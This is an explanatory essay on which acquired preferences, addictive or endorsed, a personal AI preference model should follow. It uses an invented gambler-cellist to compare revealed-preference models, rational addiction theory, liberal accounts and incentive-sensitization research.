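# Addiction and acquired cravings: which new preferences should a personal preference model follow?

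## Addiction as a change in what a person prefers

A personal preference model is an AI system that represents one individual's preferences and uses them to predict, advise or act for that person. It might choose music, order groceries, or decide which notifications should interrupt them. Addiction is a hard case for such a system because someone with an addiction has acquired a new preference, at least in the sense that they now choose something far more often than they once did, but they may also wish to be rid of it. The system then has to either work against that wish or override what the person does day after day.

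*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that people's preferences change. People act on several layers of preference at once, from momentary urges through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values, and each layer shifts with age, circumstances and repeated action. Yet research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, has mostly treated preferences as fixed. Because preferences change, a system that serves one person for years needs a way to decide which changes to follow.

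### How a model reads preferences from choices

Many of these systems rely on revealed preference, an idea from economics that infers what people prefer from what they choose, not from what they say. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace this idea into machine learning. It underlies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer the rewards that would explain someone's behaviour. It also underlies many recommender systems, whose designers assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

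People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual formula leaves room for noise. Under the rule that researchers call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice c grows with the exponential of its expected utility, where utility is a number standing for how strongly the person prefers an outcome:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. Suppose there are only two options, β is 1, and the alternative has a utility of zero. The rule then reduces to the simple logit model:

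P = e^u / (1 + e^u), which rearranges to u = ln(P / (1 − P))

An invented person, Dana, shows how this applies to an addiction. In the same spring she takes up the cello and installs a betting app. Every evening after dinner she can practise, and every night in bed she can open the app. In the first weeks she does each about 1 time in 10. Within a year she does each 7 times in 10.

For the cello, the early utility is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, and the later one is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The change from negative to positive means that Dana used to prefer the alternative and, according to the model, now prefers to practise. The utility rose by about 3.04, which means the odds of her practising went up by a factor of 21. The calculation for the betting app is identical, because the only input is how often she chose it.

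Dana sees the two changes differently. She is glad to have the cello in her life and would be sorry to lose it. She has deleted and reinstalled the betting app four times, and she has gambled away the money she was saving for a better instrument.

The model correctly forecasts a 70% chance that Dana will bet tonight. The problem comes when someone also treats that number as a measure of what she wants, and so of what an assistant should help her get. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the word "preference" is ambiguous here. Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options, which can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment that one option is better. Dana's preference for the cello fits all three readings. With the betting app, she is clearly disposed to bet but judges that not betting is better. Whether she even enjoys it is a separate question,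 since a person can want something without liking it.

Current designs model preferences with more than a simple tally of choices. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that runs on one user's own devices and represents that user's long-term tendencies as a list of numerical weights. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent that keeps an explicit memory of each user's preferences, asks a question when an instruction is ambiguous, and revises the memory when the user corrects it afterwards. In their running example, a user called Kate wants Coke one day, tea another day because she is sleepy, and later coffee, and the agent updates its memory after each mistake. They also prove that, even when every instruction looks clear, an agent that never learns from feedback after acting keeps making errors at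 a steady rate, whereas one that updates at the first error makes about one mistake per change of preference.

In that proof, a mistake is any action other than the best one under the user's current preferences. This definition seems right for drinks but is less comfortable for Dana at midnight. If her current preference is whatever moves her to open the app, an agent that opens it for her has made no mistake. She could tell the agent one sober morning to keep the app away from her, and the memory would store that instruction. But the design is meant to let newer corrections revise older ones, and she may well give a correction at midnight that replaces the instruction.

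Waiting to see whether a change lasts doesn't help much either. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for systems that learn continually from a user's behaviour and explicit feedback, and says the key challenge is telling stable signal from transient noise. Making that distinction would protect Dana from an assistant that overreacts to one bad week. But she has been betting for a year, and her betting is now as stable as her cello practice.

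### What makes it an addiction

Clinicians define addiction by a pattern of behaviour and its consequences. The current entry for gambling disorder in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, lists three features (reproduced in Find-A-Code, *6C50 Gambling disorder*, 2026). The person has impaired control over when, how much and how long they gamble, gives gambling increasing priority until it crowds out other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause significant distress or impairment, normally over at least 12 months.

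The previous edition of the ICD classed gambling disorder with the disorders of habit and impulse, according to *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11*. ICD-11 groups it with drug and alcohol disorders. Naomi Fineberg, a psychiatrist writing in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, welcomes the change because it treats a single process, addiction, as central to a wide range of harmful behaviours, whether or not they involve a drug.

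Only impaired control and continuation despite harm separate Dana's betting from her cello playing. Increasing priority also fits the cello quite well, since playing it has displaced most of what she used to do after dinner. She still might not qualify for a diagnosis, which requires sufficiently severe distress or impairment. The World Health Organization's *Gambling* (2024) estimates that about 1.2% of the world's adults have gambling disorder and that people who gamble at harmful levels account for around 60% of losses. A personal preference model would have many more users like Dana, who keep trying and failing to stop something, than users with a diagnosis.

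Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, as in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on social media by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026). Habit formation means that using something now increases how much one uses it later. A self-control problem means that a person intends to cut down in future but finds it hard to follow through when the time comes. Each makes the other worse, because every lapse strengthens the habit and so makes the next attempt to cut down harder. *Digital addiction* notes that the clinical features of gambling disorder closely match these two parts. The economic definition also has a practical advantage for anyone building a model, because one can try to measure both parts.

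### Why habit formation alone is no fault

Habit formation is not enough on its own in that definition, so a model cannot simply distrust every want that grows when it is satisfied. Becker and Murphy (1988) show why in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now increases their future consumption of it, and they accept that this means people get addicted to work, music and religion as well as to alcohol and cocaine. In their model, past use builds up a stock, which they call consumption capital, that wears away over time.

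A simple version of the same idea for Dana would be u = −2.2 + kS, where S is the stock left by past evenings and k is how strongly that stock affects u. S starts at zero, and kS reaches about 3.04 after a year. The equation applies equally well to both activities. Practising makes the cello more rewarding to play, which is habit formation by the strict definition, as is nearly all learning. Allcott and colleagues say that habit formation by itself need not make anyone worse off, because it may reflect learning or investment.

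The stock's effect on later enjoyment is a more promising place to look. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, separate "beneficial" addiction, such as to good music, from "harmful" addiction, such as to heroin. Past listening builds skill, so each further hour yields more appreciation. Past heroin use reduces the euphoria from a given dose, and the user may take more of the drug while getting less from it. They deny that tastes change in either case. On their account, Dana has the same tastes as always, but the amount she can get from an evening's practice has changed. A model based only on her choices could not distinguish this from a real change of taste, and it needs a way to handle the betting in either case.

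Ordinary acquired tastes are like Dana's taste for the cello. Someone who disliked olives at twenty and eats them daily at forty has formed a habit, possibly a strong one, but doesn't keep planning to stop and failing. Allcott and colleagues draw a similar distinction between app features that are merely engaging and those that are addictive. Engaging features make people want to allow themselves more of the app in future, while addictive features make them want to restrict their future use, even though they go on using it in the moment. If Dana planned her evening over breakfast, she would include the cello and leave out the betting.

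Physical dependence differs from addiction, although people often confuse the two in everyday speech. In physical dependence, the body has adapted to a drug, so stopping abruptly causes withdrawal. *Optimizing Opioid Use in Pain Management* stresses that this can happen during appropriate medical treatment, and *Drug dependence is not addiction* explains that people can have either withdrawal or addiction without the other. Nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes dependent, but around 8% or fewer of patients on long-term opioid treatment for pain develop an addiction. Clinicians who mistake dependence for addiction leave patients in pain. A preference model could make the same mistake if it took a patient's unvarying daily dose, and alarm at missing it, as signs of a compulsion to be discouraged.

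### The two errors

A personal preference model can therefore go wrong with Dana in two ways. It can follow a captured want, which is an acquired want that drives her choices but that she disowns, or would disown on reflection. For example, it might put the betting app at the top of her screen at eleven at night, or move money so that her stake clears. It can also block endorsed growth, which is a lasting change in what she wants that she accepts on reflection as an improvement or as her own. For example, it might keep filling her evenings with the television she watched before that spring, or flag her practice as a worrying new fixation.

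Simple policies get one of Dana's new preferences right and the other wrong. A model that always follows the latest data gets the cello right but the betting wrong. A model that keeps to Dana's preferences from before that spring rejects the betting but also misses the cello. Distrusting any steep rise is no better, because the two curves have the same slope.

Habit formation also makes both errors partly self-confirming. If an assistant makes it easier for Dana to open the betting app, it adds to the stock of past betting that makes her want to bet again, and the next round of data will show a stronger preference for betting. If it crowds out her cello practice instead, her skill fades and the cello becomes less worth choosing, so her interest looks in the data like a passing enthusiasm. This second kind of damage is probably harder to notice, because Dana can see the money leaving her account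 but is unlikely to complain about skill she never developed.

Kanwal and Tran report that public health and psychology regard preferences around smoking and drug use as distorted by addiction, among other things, and so as legitimate targets for intervention. That presumption is easier to defend when the behaviour is known in advance to be smoking than in a personal preference model, which has to deal with whatever its user takes up.

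Accounts differ on which acquired wants a model should follow. One tradition in economics denies that following Dana's desire to bet is necessarily a mistake, because people can enter addictions knowingly and their choices remain the best evidence of what they want. A proposal with roots in neuroscience is to follow what Dana likes when she gets it and discount the pull she feels beforehand. Many philosophers would instead follow the wants she endorses, as shown by her second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. Others would trust a want less if it came about through manipulation or through a process she would reject if she understood it. Some see a conflict between Dana's preferences at breakfast and her preferences at midnight, so someone has to decide which should count.

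## The case for following addictive preferences as they are

If an addictive preference is like any other, there is no more reason for a personal preference model to discount Dana's betting than her cello practice. Some economists and philosophers defend roughly this view. Becker and Murphy made the boldest case for it, arguing that addictions, even strong ones, usually come from forward-looking choices by people with stable underlying tastes. They call these choices rational in the weak sense that the person follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time, even if that person cares very little about the future.

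### How someone could choose an addiction

In their model, a person's welfare at any moment depends on how much of the addictive good they consume now (c), on everything else they consume, and on S, the stock of past consumption, which wears away at a steady rate δ:

dS/dt = c − δS

When the good is harmful, a larger stock of past consumption makes the person worse off overall but also raises the value of consuming one more unit. Someone who has drunk heavily for years may feel worse than a new drinker on most days but still gain more from the next drink.

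A forward-looking person also weighs what Becker and Murphy call the full price, which is the money price plus the value of the future harm that today's use will cause by adding to the stock. As the stock grows, the appetite for the good and its full price can both rise, so consumption could go either way. When the appetite rises faster, past use leads to more present use, and economists call this adjacent complementarity. It occurs when

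(σ + 2δ) · α_cs > −α_ss

Here α_cs is how much the stock raises the value of an extra unit, −α_ss is how quickly the harm from the stock accelerates, and σ is the person's discount rate. Addiction is therefore more likely in people who discount the future heavily and with goods whose past effects wear off quickly. The condition also covers beneficial habits such as jogging, whose future effects lower their full price.

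A toy example shows how a careful planner could end up addicted. Suppose Dana decides once a year whether to bet. A year of betting gives her the habit, and a year without betting removes it. She gives next year's welfare 0.9 times the weight of this year's. The invented numbers below are her welfare for the year.

| Dana's situation | She doesn't bet | She bets | Gain from betting |
|---|---|---|---|
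| Ordinary year, no habit | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Miserable year, no habit | −20 | −10 | 10 |
| Ordinary year, with the habit | −12 | −1 | 11 |

The habit makes an ordinary year worse for her whatever she does, but it raises the gain from betting from 3 to 11. If she keeps the habit, she loses 1 every year, which adds up to 10 at her discount rate. Discounted back to the year before, the future loss from starting is 9.

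In an ordinary year, Dana would gain only 3 from betting, and she doesn't start. Then, in one miserable year, betting is worth 10 to her, and she starts, knowing what will follow. When the bad year is over, she carries on because stopping would make her worse off by 12 at once, while carrying on makes her worse off by 10 in total. She has made no mistake at any point, although she would now prefer never to have had the habit. If she were less patient and gave next year only half the weight of this one, she would start even in an ordinary year, because the future harm would count as only 1.

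Becker and Murphy use this kind of reasoning to explain how a divorce, a bereavement or service in Vietnam could leave a rational person permanently addicted, though they note that most veterans who were addicted to drugs there stopped after coming home. They also use it to answer critics who say that the theory implies happy addicts. They reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if prevented from consuming. An assistant that locked Dana out of the app would move her from −1 to −12 for the year.

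The theory can also explain sudden quitting. If Dana finds a way of stopping that would lose her 8 instead of 12, she should stop at once, because she would lose 10 by carrying on. In the full model, a strongly addictive good has a threshold stock, above which consumption rises and below which it falls towards zero. Becker and Murphy think this is why relatively few people smoke or use cocaine in small, steady amounts.

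### The test on cigarette prices

Researchers can test the theory by looking at how smokers behave when they know that cigarettes will cost more next year. Smokers who plan ahead have a reason to smoke less this year, because smoking now strengthens a habit that will soon be more expensive, while those who ignore the future will carry on as before until the price changes.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this response in cigarette sales across the American states, where taxes had changed prices by different amounts at different times. In their 1990 working paper of the same title, which used data from 1955 to 1985, they estimated that a permanent 10% price rise cuts consumption by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run, as smokers' stocks of past consumption shrink. A 10% rise lasting only one year cuts consumption by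 3% that year, 1.5% the year after, and about 0.7% the year before.

The drop in the year before distinguishes the two kinds of smoker, and Becker and colleagues use such effects to reject the idea that smokers ignore the future. Their estimates fit the rational theory less well in other respects. They imply that smokers value next year's welfare at between 0.31 and 0.64 of this year's, which the economists find implausible and attribute to smokers not fully foreseeing prices. In a more general version of their model, the effect of future prices is close to zero. Smokers with present bias, who give extra weight to immediate rewards and so reverse their plans when it is time to act, could also anticipate a price rise and respond to it. The results are decent evidence that smokers look ahead, but they don't show whether smokers then do what they planned.

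### The liberal account

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu defend addictive preferences on other grounds in *A Liberal Account of Addiction* (2010). They make three claims, which *Pleasure and Addiction* (Kennett, Matthews and Snoek, 2013) quotes. The first is that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, which Foddy and Savulescu take to be appetites for pleasure. The second is that we do not know whether someone with an addiction values anything more than satisfying those desires. The third is that we do not know whether the person acts autonomously when taking drugs. Because the last two claims are about what we do not know, they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to override the person's choice.

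Foddy and Savulescu first attack the idea that changes in the brain show that addiction is a disease. As Nordenfelt summarises their point in *On Concepts and Theories of Addiction*, any pleasurable experience, including drinking coffee, having sex and exercising, releases dopamine and activates the brain's reward pathways. If changes of this kind made heroin use a disease, regularly eating sugar would be one too. Savulescu (2010), in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, lists gambling with heroin, sugar and the internet, and says that they differ in degree and not in kind. He concedes that people with addictions can come to want a drug more than they like it, but says this is true of everything on his list.

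Their argument about autonomy depends on which test one uses. A substantive test requires a person's preferences to be reasonable, and Nordenfelt reports that they reject it because many ordinary actions would fail. A procedural test requires only that someone can process information and choose in line with their own preferences. People with addictions often do this well, since getting an illegal drug can take a lot of planning. Many regret their choices afterwards, but so do people who overeat or lose their tempers. Others have no regrets and endorse their desire for the drug. Most people with a drug habit quit by the age of 35, and some stop for reasons such as pregnancy, which would be surprising if they were compelled to use drugs.

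Foddy and Savulescu attribute the common belief that addiction destroys autonomy to a hidden disapproval of pleasure. In their view, rival theories rest on the assumption that a good life has little room for intense, selfish pleasures, and then class anyone who pursues them as ill or weak. They also think this disapproval distorts what drug users say about themselves, because users who admit to taking a drug for enjoyment meet contempt and learn to describe themselves as helpless instead. Some of the harm people attribute to drugs comes from the laws and stigma surrounding them.

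This charge applies to anyone designing a preference model. A designer who listed suspicious new habits would probably include betting and pornography but leave out marathon running, even for a user whose training was ruining her knees and her marriage. The list would mostly reflect the designer's own tastes unless the designer could say what the habits on it had in common besides being disreputable.

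The evidence on incentives gives the liberals some support. Savulescu says that drug users offered $100 to stay clean did so, and that nobody could cure their own cancer for $100. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whom he was answering, replied that diseases need not all resemble cancer, and that we should look at the worst cases of addiction. Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, discusses studies of airline pilots and physicians with addictions who would lose their jobs if they failed drug tests. Between 80% and 90% abstained. Noggle finds the remaining 10% to 20% more striking, because they kept using drugs with their careers at stake. For a model that serves one person, which of these groups the user belongs to matters more than the average.

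### What drugs do for people

The philosopher Hanna Pickard agrees with the liberals that most drug use is ordinary, voluntary behaviour. In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, Pickard (2026) rejects both the view that addiction is a moral failing and the view that it is a brain disease. She doesn't deny that brain pathology explains some people's drug use, but in an interview on Overthink's *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, she denies that it explains everyone's. Her doubts began in a clinic where patients signed contracts to stop using drugs, and other members of their group added messages of support. The contracts helped many but not all of the patients, and she could not see how a piece of paper could cure a brain disease.

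She instead asks what the drug does for the person. Drugs relieve pain, misery and boredom, and provide pleasure and company. Some people use them to harm themselves. Others have come to value being an addict as an identity, and struggle to imagine who they would be without it.

Pickard supports the point about identity with an informal study by the psychologist Robert West. West asked long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they thought of themselves as smokers or ex-smokers, and half gave each answer. Six months later, half of those who had called themselves ex-smokers were still not smoking, while all those who had called themselves smokers had relapsed. People with better chances of staying abstinent may have been more willing to call themselves ex-smokers, but Pickard reports that later, larger studies also link a non-addict identity with staying abstinent.

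The title of her book refers to a well-known kind of experiment, in which a rat alone in a cage, with almost nothing else to do, presses a lever for cocaine until it dies. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment in which Lenoir and colleagues gave rats a choice between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. The rats had tried both repeatedly and could have only one at a time. The sweet water was preferred by 94% of them, although other measures confirmed that they found the cocaine rewarding.

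Company can be an even stronger alternative to drugs. Marco Venniro led experiments at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) in which rats chose between a drug and time with another rat. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that they chose company over both drugs. According to *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), they did so regardless of the dose or how long they had been abstinent, even if they scored high on a measure of addiction. The preference was weaker when the rats had to wait for company.

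*Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports a different result for alcohol. Rats of a common laboratory strain almost always chose it over another rat's company, whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger and whether or not the rats making the choice had been living alone. Another team independently found the same preference. It is unclear why the results differ from those of the earlier experiments, but one major difference is how the rats received the drug.

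These experiments help the liberal case, since they suggest that a desire for drugs competes with other desires and often loses. They also weaken the inference from what someone chooses to how much they value it. A rat that takes cocaine when it has nothing else shows only that it prefers cocaine to nothing. Dana opens the betting app in bed, when her friends are asleep and the neighbours would object if she played the cello. Her 70% may partly reflect how little else is available.

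### Where Pickard parts from the liberals

Pickard thinks drug use becomes addiction when it counts profoundly against the user's own good. The liberals avoid any such standard. Pickard's standard varies from person to person because it depends partly on what each person thinks makes life worthwhile, but she thinks people can also be wrong about what is good for them. Someone in denial may refuse to see that drugs are causing their problems, or that those problems matter more to them than the drug does.

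Pickard's hardest case is a man called Jake, a patient of the physician Gabor Maté. Jake says that for 15 years he has cared more about cocaine than about his loved ones, and adds, "I don't know who to be without it." Pickard doesn't think he is in denial. He knows what he values, but she believes that, for his own sake, he ought to value something else. A liberal who refuses to judge Jake's values has no basis for saying this.

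Pickard says nobody can judge another person's life from an armchair, so the right response is a long, respectful conversation in which one may challenge what the person says. She would then help Jake imagine a different life and start living it bit by bit. Her book deals only with drugs, so applying it to Dana's betting is an extension, but a model that followed Pickard would at least ask Dana what the betting was doing for her and be prepared to question her answer.

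### Do failed attempts to quit count against autonomy?

Kennett and colleagues argue that the liberal account misdescribes many of the people it covers. They interviewed 69 people dependent on opioids or alcohol. Because Foddy and Savulescu say that stigma distorts what drug users tell professionals, the interviewers explained that they were philosophers with no role in treatment, and they avoided judgmental questions. Some participants asked the interviewers whether they wanted the socially accepted explanation or the real one.

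The answers varied. Some people had used drugs mainly for pleasure throughout, and one said, "I love using; I just don't like the shit that comes with it." Even they tended to think that drugs were spoiling the pleasurable life they wanted, yet they found it extraordinarily hard to stop. Others had enjoyed the drug at first but carried on after the pleasure faded, and one described using as "more or less like a chore". Still others could recall no enjoyable period at all, and one said, "I mostly remember trying to stop all the time."

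Kennett and colleagues accept the procedural test of autonomy, so they don't need to claim that there is anything wrong with pleasure. They object to comparing addiction with ordinary weakness of will. A dieter who eats chocolate wants it and likes it, despite judging that it would be better not to eat it. Some of the people they interviewed neither liked the drug nor valued it, but still wanted it and took it. In such cases, repeated failed attempts to quit are evidence that a person's values no longer control what they do. Kennett and colleagues also think that people make too much of the response to incentives, because someone may be quite flexible about when and how to get a drug while the goal of getting it hardly changes.

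Liberals can reply that a failed attempt to quit often shows only that the person tried a method that didn't suit them. Becker and Murphy describe a smoker who tries a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, before finding a method that makes stopping bearable. A rational person should expect to fail several times, since stopping is painful and nobody knows in advance which method will work for them. They compare people who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In both cases, the person will act once they find a way to make the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

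This is a good account of someone who keeps trying new methods, but it fits Dana less well because she has deleted the same app four times. If she were searching rationally, she would presumably have learned by now that deleting it doesn't work, unless her circumstances had changed.

One could also reply that people who no longer enjoy a drug still take it for relief from craving or withdrawal, and that relief is a reward. Kennett and colleagues agree that this is true of some of their interviewees, but warn against applying it to everyone. If "reward" means whatever moves a person to act, then everyone who takes a drug is seeking a reward by definition, and the claim explains nothing. The same warning applies to the utility a model calculates from Dana's choices, which would be the same whether she was enjoying herself, escaping from something or hating it.

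Liberals could also maintain that we don't know which of Dana's views is the real one. She regrets her betting in the morning and wants to bet at night, and they see no neutral reason to favour the morning view. Kennett and colleagues respond by asking what would ever count as a loss of autonomy on this view. Foddy and Savulescu accept that some people with addictions may lack autonomy, so they need a way to recognise those people. A history of trying and failing to stop, with no pleasure to explain the failure, seems as good a sign as any.

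### What this view would mean for Dana

A model built on the liberal view would treat Dana's betting like her other strong tastes. It would keep the app easy to open, pay her stake when she asked, and perhaps look for better odds as it would for cheaper groceries. It would also support her cello practice well, because it would not treat a taste as suspect for growing with use.

The model need not be passive, however. A rational planner needs to know the full consequences of a habit, so the model should tell Dana how much she has lost so far and how much more she is likely to bet next year if she continues. Such information can change behaviour. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per head had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. When Dana says that she wants to stop, the model could treat this as a search for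 a better method and suggest something other than deleting the app again. It could also offer her something else to do at eleven at night, such as a standing call with a friend in another time zone, and then follow whichever option she chose. None of this overrides her, whereas locking the app might impose a burden on her that the model's designers would never feel.

A difficulty arises if, at midnight, Dana takes back her breakfast instruction to keep the app away. In Becker and Murphy's theory, present and future choices belong to one consistent plan, so someone who had learned nothing new since breakfast would have no reason to reverse the instruction. The liberal account does not rank her reflective preference above her momentary one. But the model has to respond, and if it opens the app because that was her latest request, it ranks the midnight preference first.

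## The case for following liking instead of wanting

Foddy and Savulescu think addictive desires are appetites for pleasure. If they are right, Dana bets because she enjoys it, and a model that helps her bet is helping her do something she likes. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish wanting, the motivational pull toward a reward, from liking, the pleasure the reward gives. They think addiction strengthens wanting and may leave liking unchanged. If that has happened to Dana, her 70% measures how strongly she is drawn to the app and is little evidence of how much she enjoys it.

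In *The neural basis of drug craving*, Robinson and Berridge (1993) tried to explain why people crave drugs and why the craving persists after long abstinence. A craving is a strong, recurrent episode of wanting that the person feels as an urge. The usual explanation was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) lists the facts that didn't fit this explanation. People become addicted to nicotine, which gives little pleasure, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. Many people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended.

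Their alternative, incentive-sensitization theory, concerns the mesolimbic dopamine system, a set of brain pathways that includes the nucleus accumbens. In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make this system respond more strongly. This change, called sensitization, is the opposite of tolerance and can last for years. A sensitized system overreacts to cues, such as the sight of the drug or a place where the person used to take it, rather than staying overactive all day. Since dopamine produces wanting and not liking, each cue makes the person want the drug more than before, even though they don't enjoy it more.

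### Experiments that separate the two

Addiction does not make people enjoy a drug more and need less of it. Sensitization should have that effect if dopamine produces pleasure, as most researchers thought in the 1980s.

Berridge and his colleagues measured pleasure by watching faces. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and so do apes, monkeys and rats. Researchers can therefore observe whether a rat likes a taste separately from whether it will work to get it. The team expected rats to show less pleasure in sugar after losing dopamine, but their expressions stayed the same. Even rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas licked their lips normally when researchers put sugar solution into their mouths. These rats never ate or drank on their own, and would have starved without tube feeding. They could still learn to find a sweet taste disgusting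 after researchers paired it with nausea, so they had kept both their pleasure in food and their ability to learn about it.

Raising dopamine has the opposite effect. *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2013) describes the key experiments, by Cindy Wyvell. She trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, on other days, taught them that a certain noise meant free sugar. She then injected some of them with amphetamine, which releases dopamine, directly into the brain. These rats showed no more pleasure in sugar than the others, and in silence they pressed the lever no more often. When the noise came on, both groups pressed more, though they got no sugar. The amphetamine group pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than the other group. The effect came and went with the noise, whereas a rat that had come to expect better sugar would have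 pressed more in silence too.

In a second experiment, Wyvell gave rats amphetamine and then left them drug-free for ten days. The noise still made them press twice as often as rats that had never had the drug.

Liking depends on different brain chemicals from wanting, and on much smaller areas of the brain. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) reports that an opioid-like drug doubled or tripled rats' pleasure reactions to sugar when it reached one spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens. Almost anywhere else in that region, the same drug made rats eat more without liking the food more. The systems for wanting are larger and easier to activate, which may be why people and animals can want a reward more than they like it.

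Researchers made rats want something painful by stimulating the amygdala, a region that can activate the wanting system, whenever the rats came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

The most striking human evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Patients rate sweet foods as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about getting them. Without medication, they are less likely than other people to develop addictions. But up to 45% of those who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, and some compulsively gamble, shop or binge on food. Others crave the medication itself and visit several neurologists for extra prescriptions, although they don't necessarily like it more than other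 patients do. In one imaging study, the amount of dopamine released in such patients correlated with how compulsively they wanted the medication, not with how much they liked it.

These patients had no history of gambling that would explain the new urge as a slowly acquired taste. To a preference model, many would presumably look like people who had discovered a hobby.

### A formula for the pull of a cue

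In standard models of learning, a cue gains a value, V, from experience, and V changes only when later rewards turn out better or worse than expected. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, add a factor κ (kappa) for the current state of the body or brain, such as hunger, intoxication or sensitization. In simplified form, the pull of the cue is either

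pull = κ × V  or  pull = V + ln κ

When the state is the same as during learning, κ is 1 and the pull equals V in both versions. Multiplying by κ makes an existing attraction stronger or weaker. Suppose the betting app's icon has a learned value of 1.3 for Dana, and a stressful day raises κ to 4. The pull that night is 5.2, though she has learned nothing new about betting, and it drops back to 1.3 when the stress passes.

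The additive version applies when something repellent becomes attractive. Zhang and colleagues taught rats that one tone came before a solution three times as salty as seawater, which the rats disliked, and that another came before sugar. They then used hormone-stimulating drugs to deplete the rats' sodium overnight, a state the rats had never been in. Before the rats tasted salt again, the researchers played the tones and recorded from neurons that track the value of rewards. The neurons now fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone. If the salt tone had a learned value of −1.3 and the depletion raised κ to 5, the new pull would be −1.3 + ln 5, or about 0.31, making the tone mildly attractive without any new learning.

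This experiment alone can't separate wanting from liking, because salt-starved rats also enjoy salt more. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second one, in which two cues came before sugar. Neurons normally responded most to the first cue, which carried the most information. After amphetamine, the response shifted toward the second cue, just before the sugar, when the pull of the sugar was greatest. The response to the sugar itself did not change.

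*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* criticizes the formula for needing two separate mechanisms where one should do, and for not describing how animals learn the values in the first place. The formula also fails to fit some dopamine recordings. In rats that had learned about a salt cue while they had plenty of sodium, the dopamine response to the cue stayed near its resting level even after sodium depletion, whereas the additive version predicts a clear rise. An older study found that rats that had worked for sugar water, and had then become averse to it, kept seeking it until they tasted it again. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an apparent contradiction between this result and the salt experiment. Zhang and colleagues answer that brains contain several systems for pursuing rewards, and that only one of them responds immediately to a change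 in the animal's state.

The formula is useful for a preference model because it separates V from κ. The logit calculation gave Dana's betting a single utility of 0.85, which averages over calm and stressful nights, and over nights with and without a notification from the app. What she thinks betting is worth may be the same on all of those nights.

### Where the theory is disputed

Many researchers accept that dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking, but it is much less settled whether sensitized wanting is the main cause of addiction.

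George Koob and his colleagues think that people with addictions mostly take drugs to escape distress, including withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that if this explained addiction, relieving the distress would cure it, and it often doesn't. Other researchers, such as Nora Volkow, have found fewer dopamine receptors of one type in people with addictions, and infer that their reward systems are underactive. In their review, Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could itself cause the loss of receptors, that some studies don't find this loss, and that drug cues still provoke strong brain responses in the same people. They also suspect that laboratory studies can miss sensitization because nothing in the laboratory suggests that a drug is coming. Similarly, flight attendants who smoke feel little craving on a long flight until it is nearly over.

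A third group explains addiction as habit, meaning an automatic response to a situation. This accounts well for the smoker who lights up after a meal without noticing, but less well for someone who has to find money and a dealer, often in a new way each day.

Some researchers argue that people and animals take opioids without needing the dopamine systems that the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction depends on. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that the theory can cover opioid addiction, but concede that this is controversial.

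The theory was also developed to explain drug addiction, so its application to Dana is less certain. Brain imaging shows that gambling cues provoke unusually strong responses in compulsive gamblers, and Robinson and Berridge now believe that some people become sensitized through the activity itself. But imaging people who already gamble compulsively can't show whether the strong responses or the compulsive gambling came first. Animal studies of uncertain rewards, the kind a betting app offers, provide some support for their view. Rats are more attracted to a cue that brings a reward half the time than to one that always does, and uncertain rewards can sensitize the dopamine system much as drugs do.

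### Between compulsion and choice

Holton and Berridge reject both the view that cravings this strong leave Dana no choice about betting and the opposite view, that she is choosing in the ordinary way.

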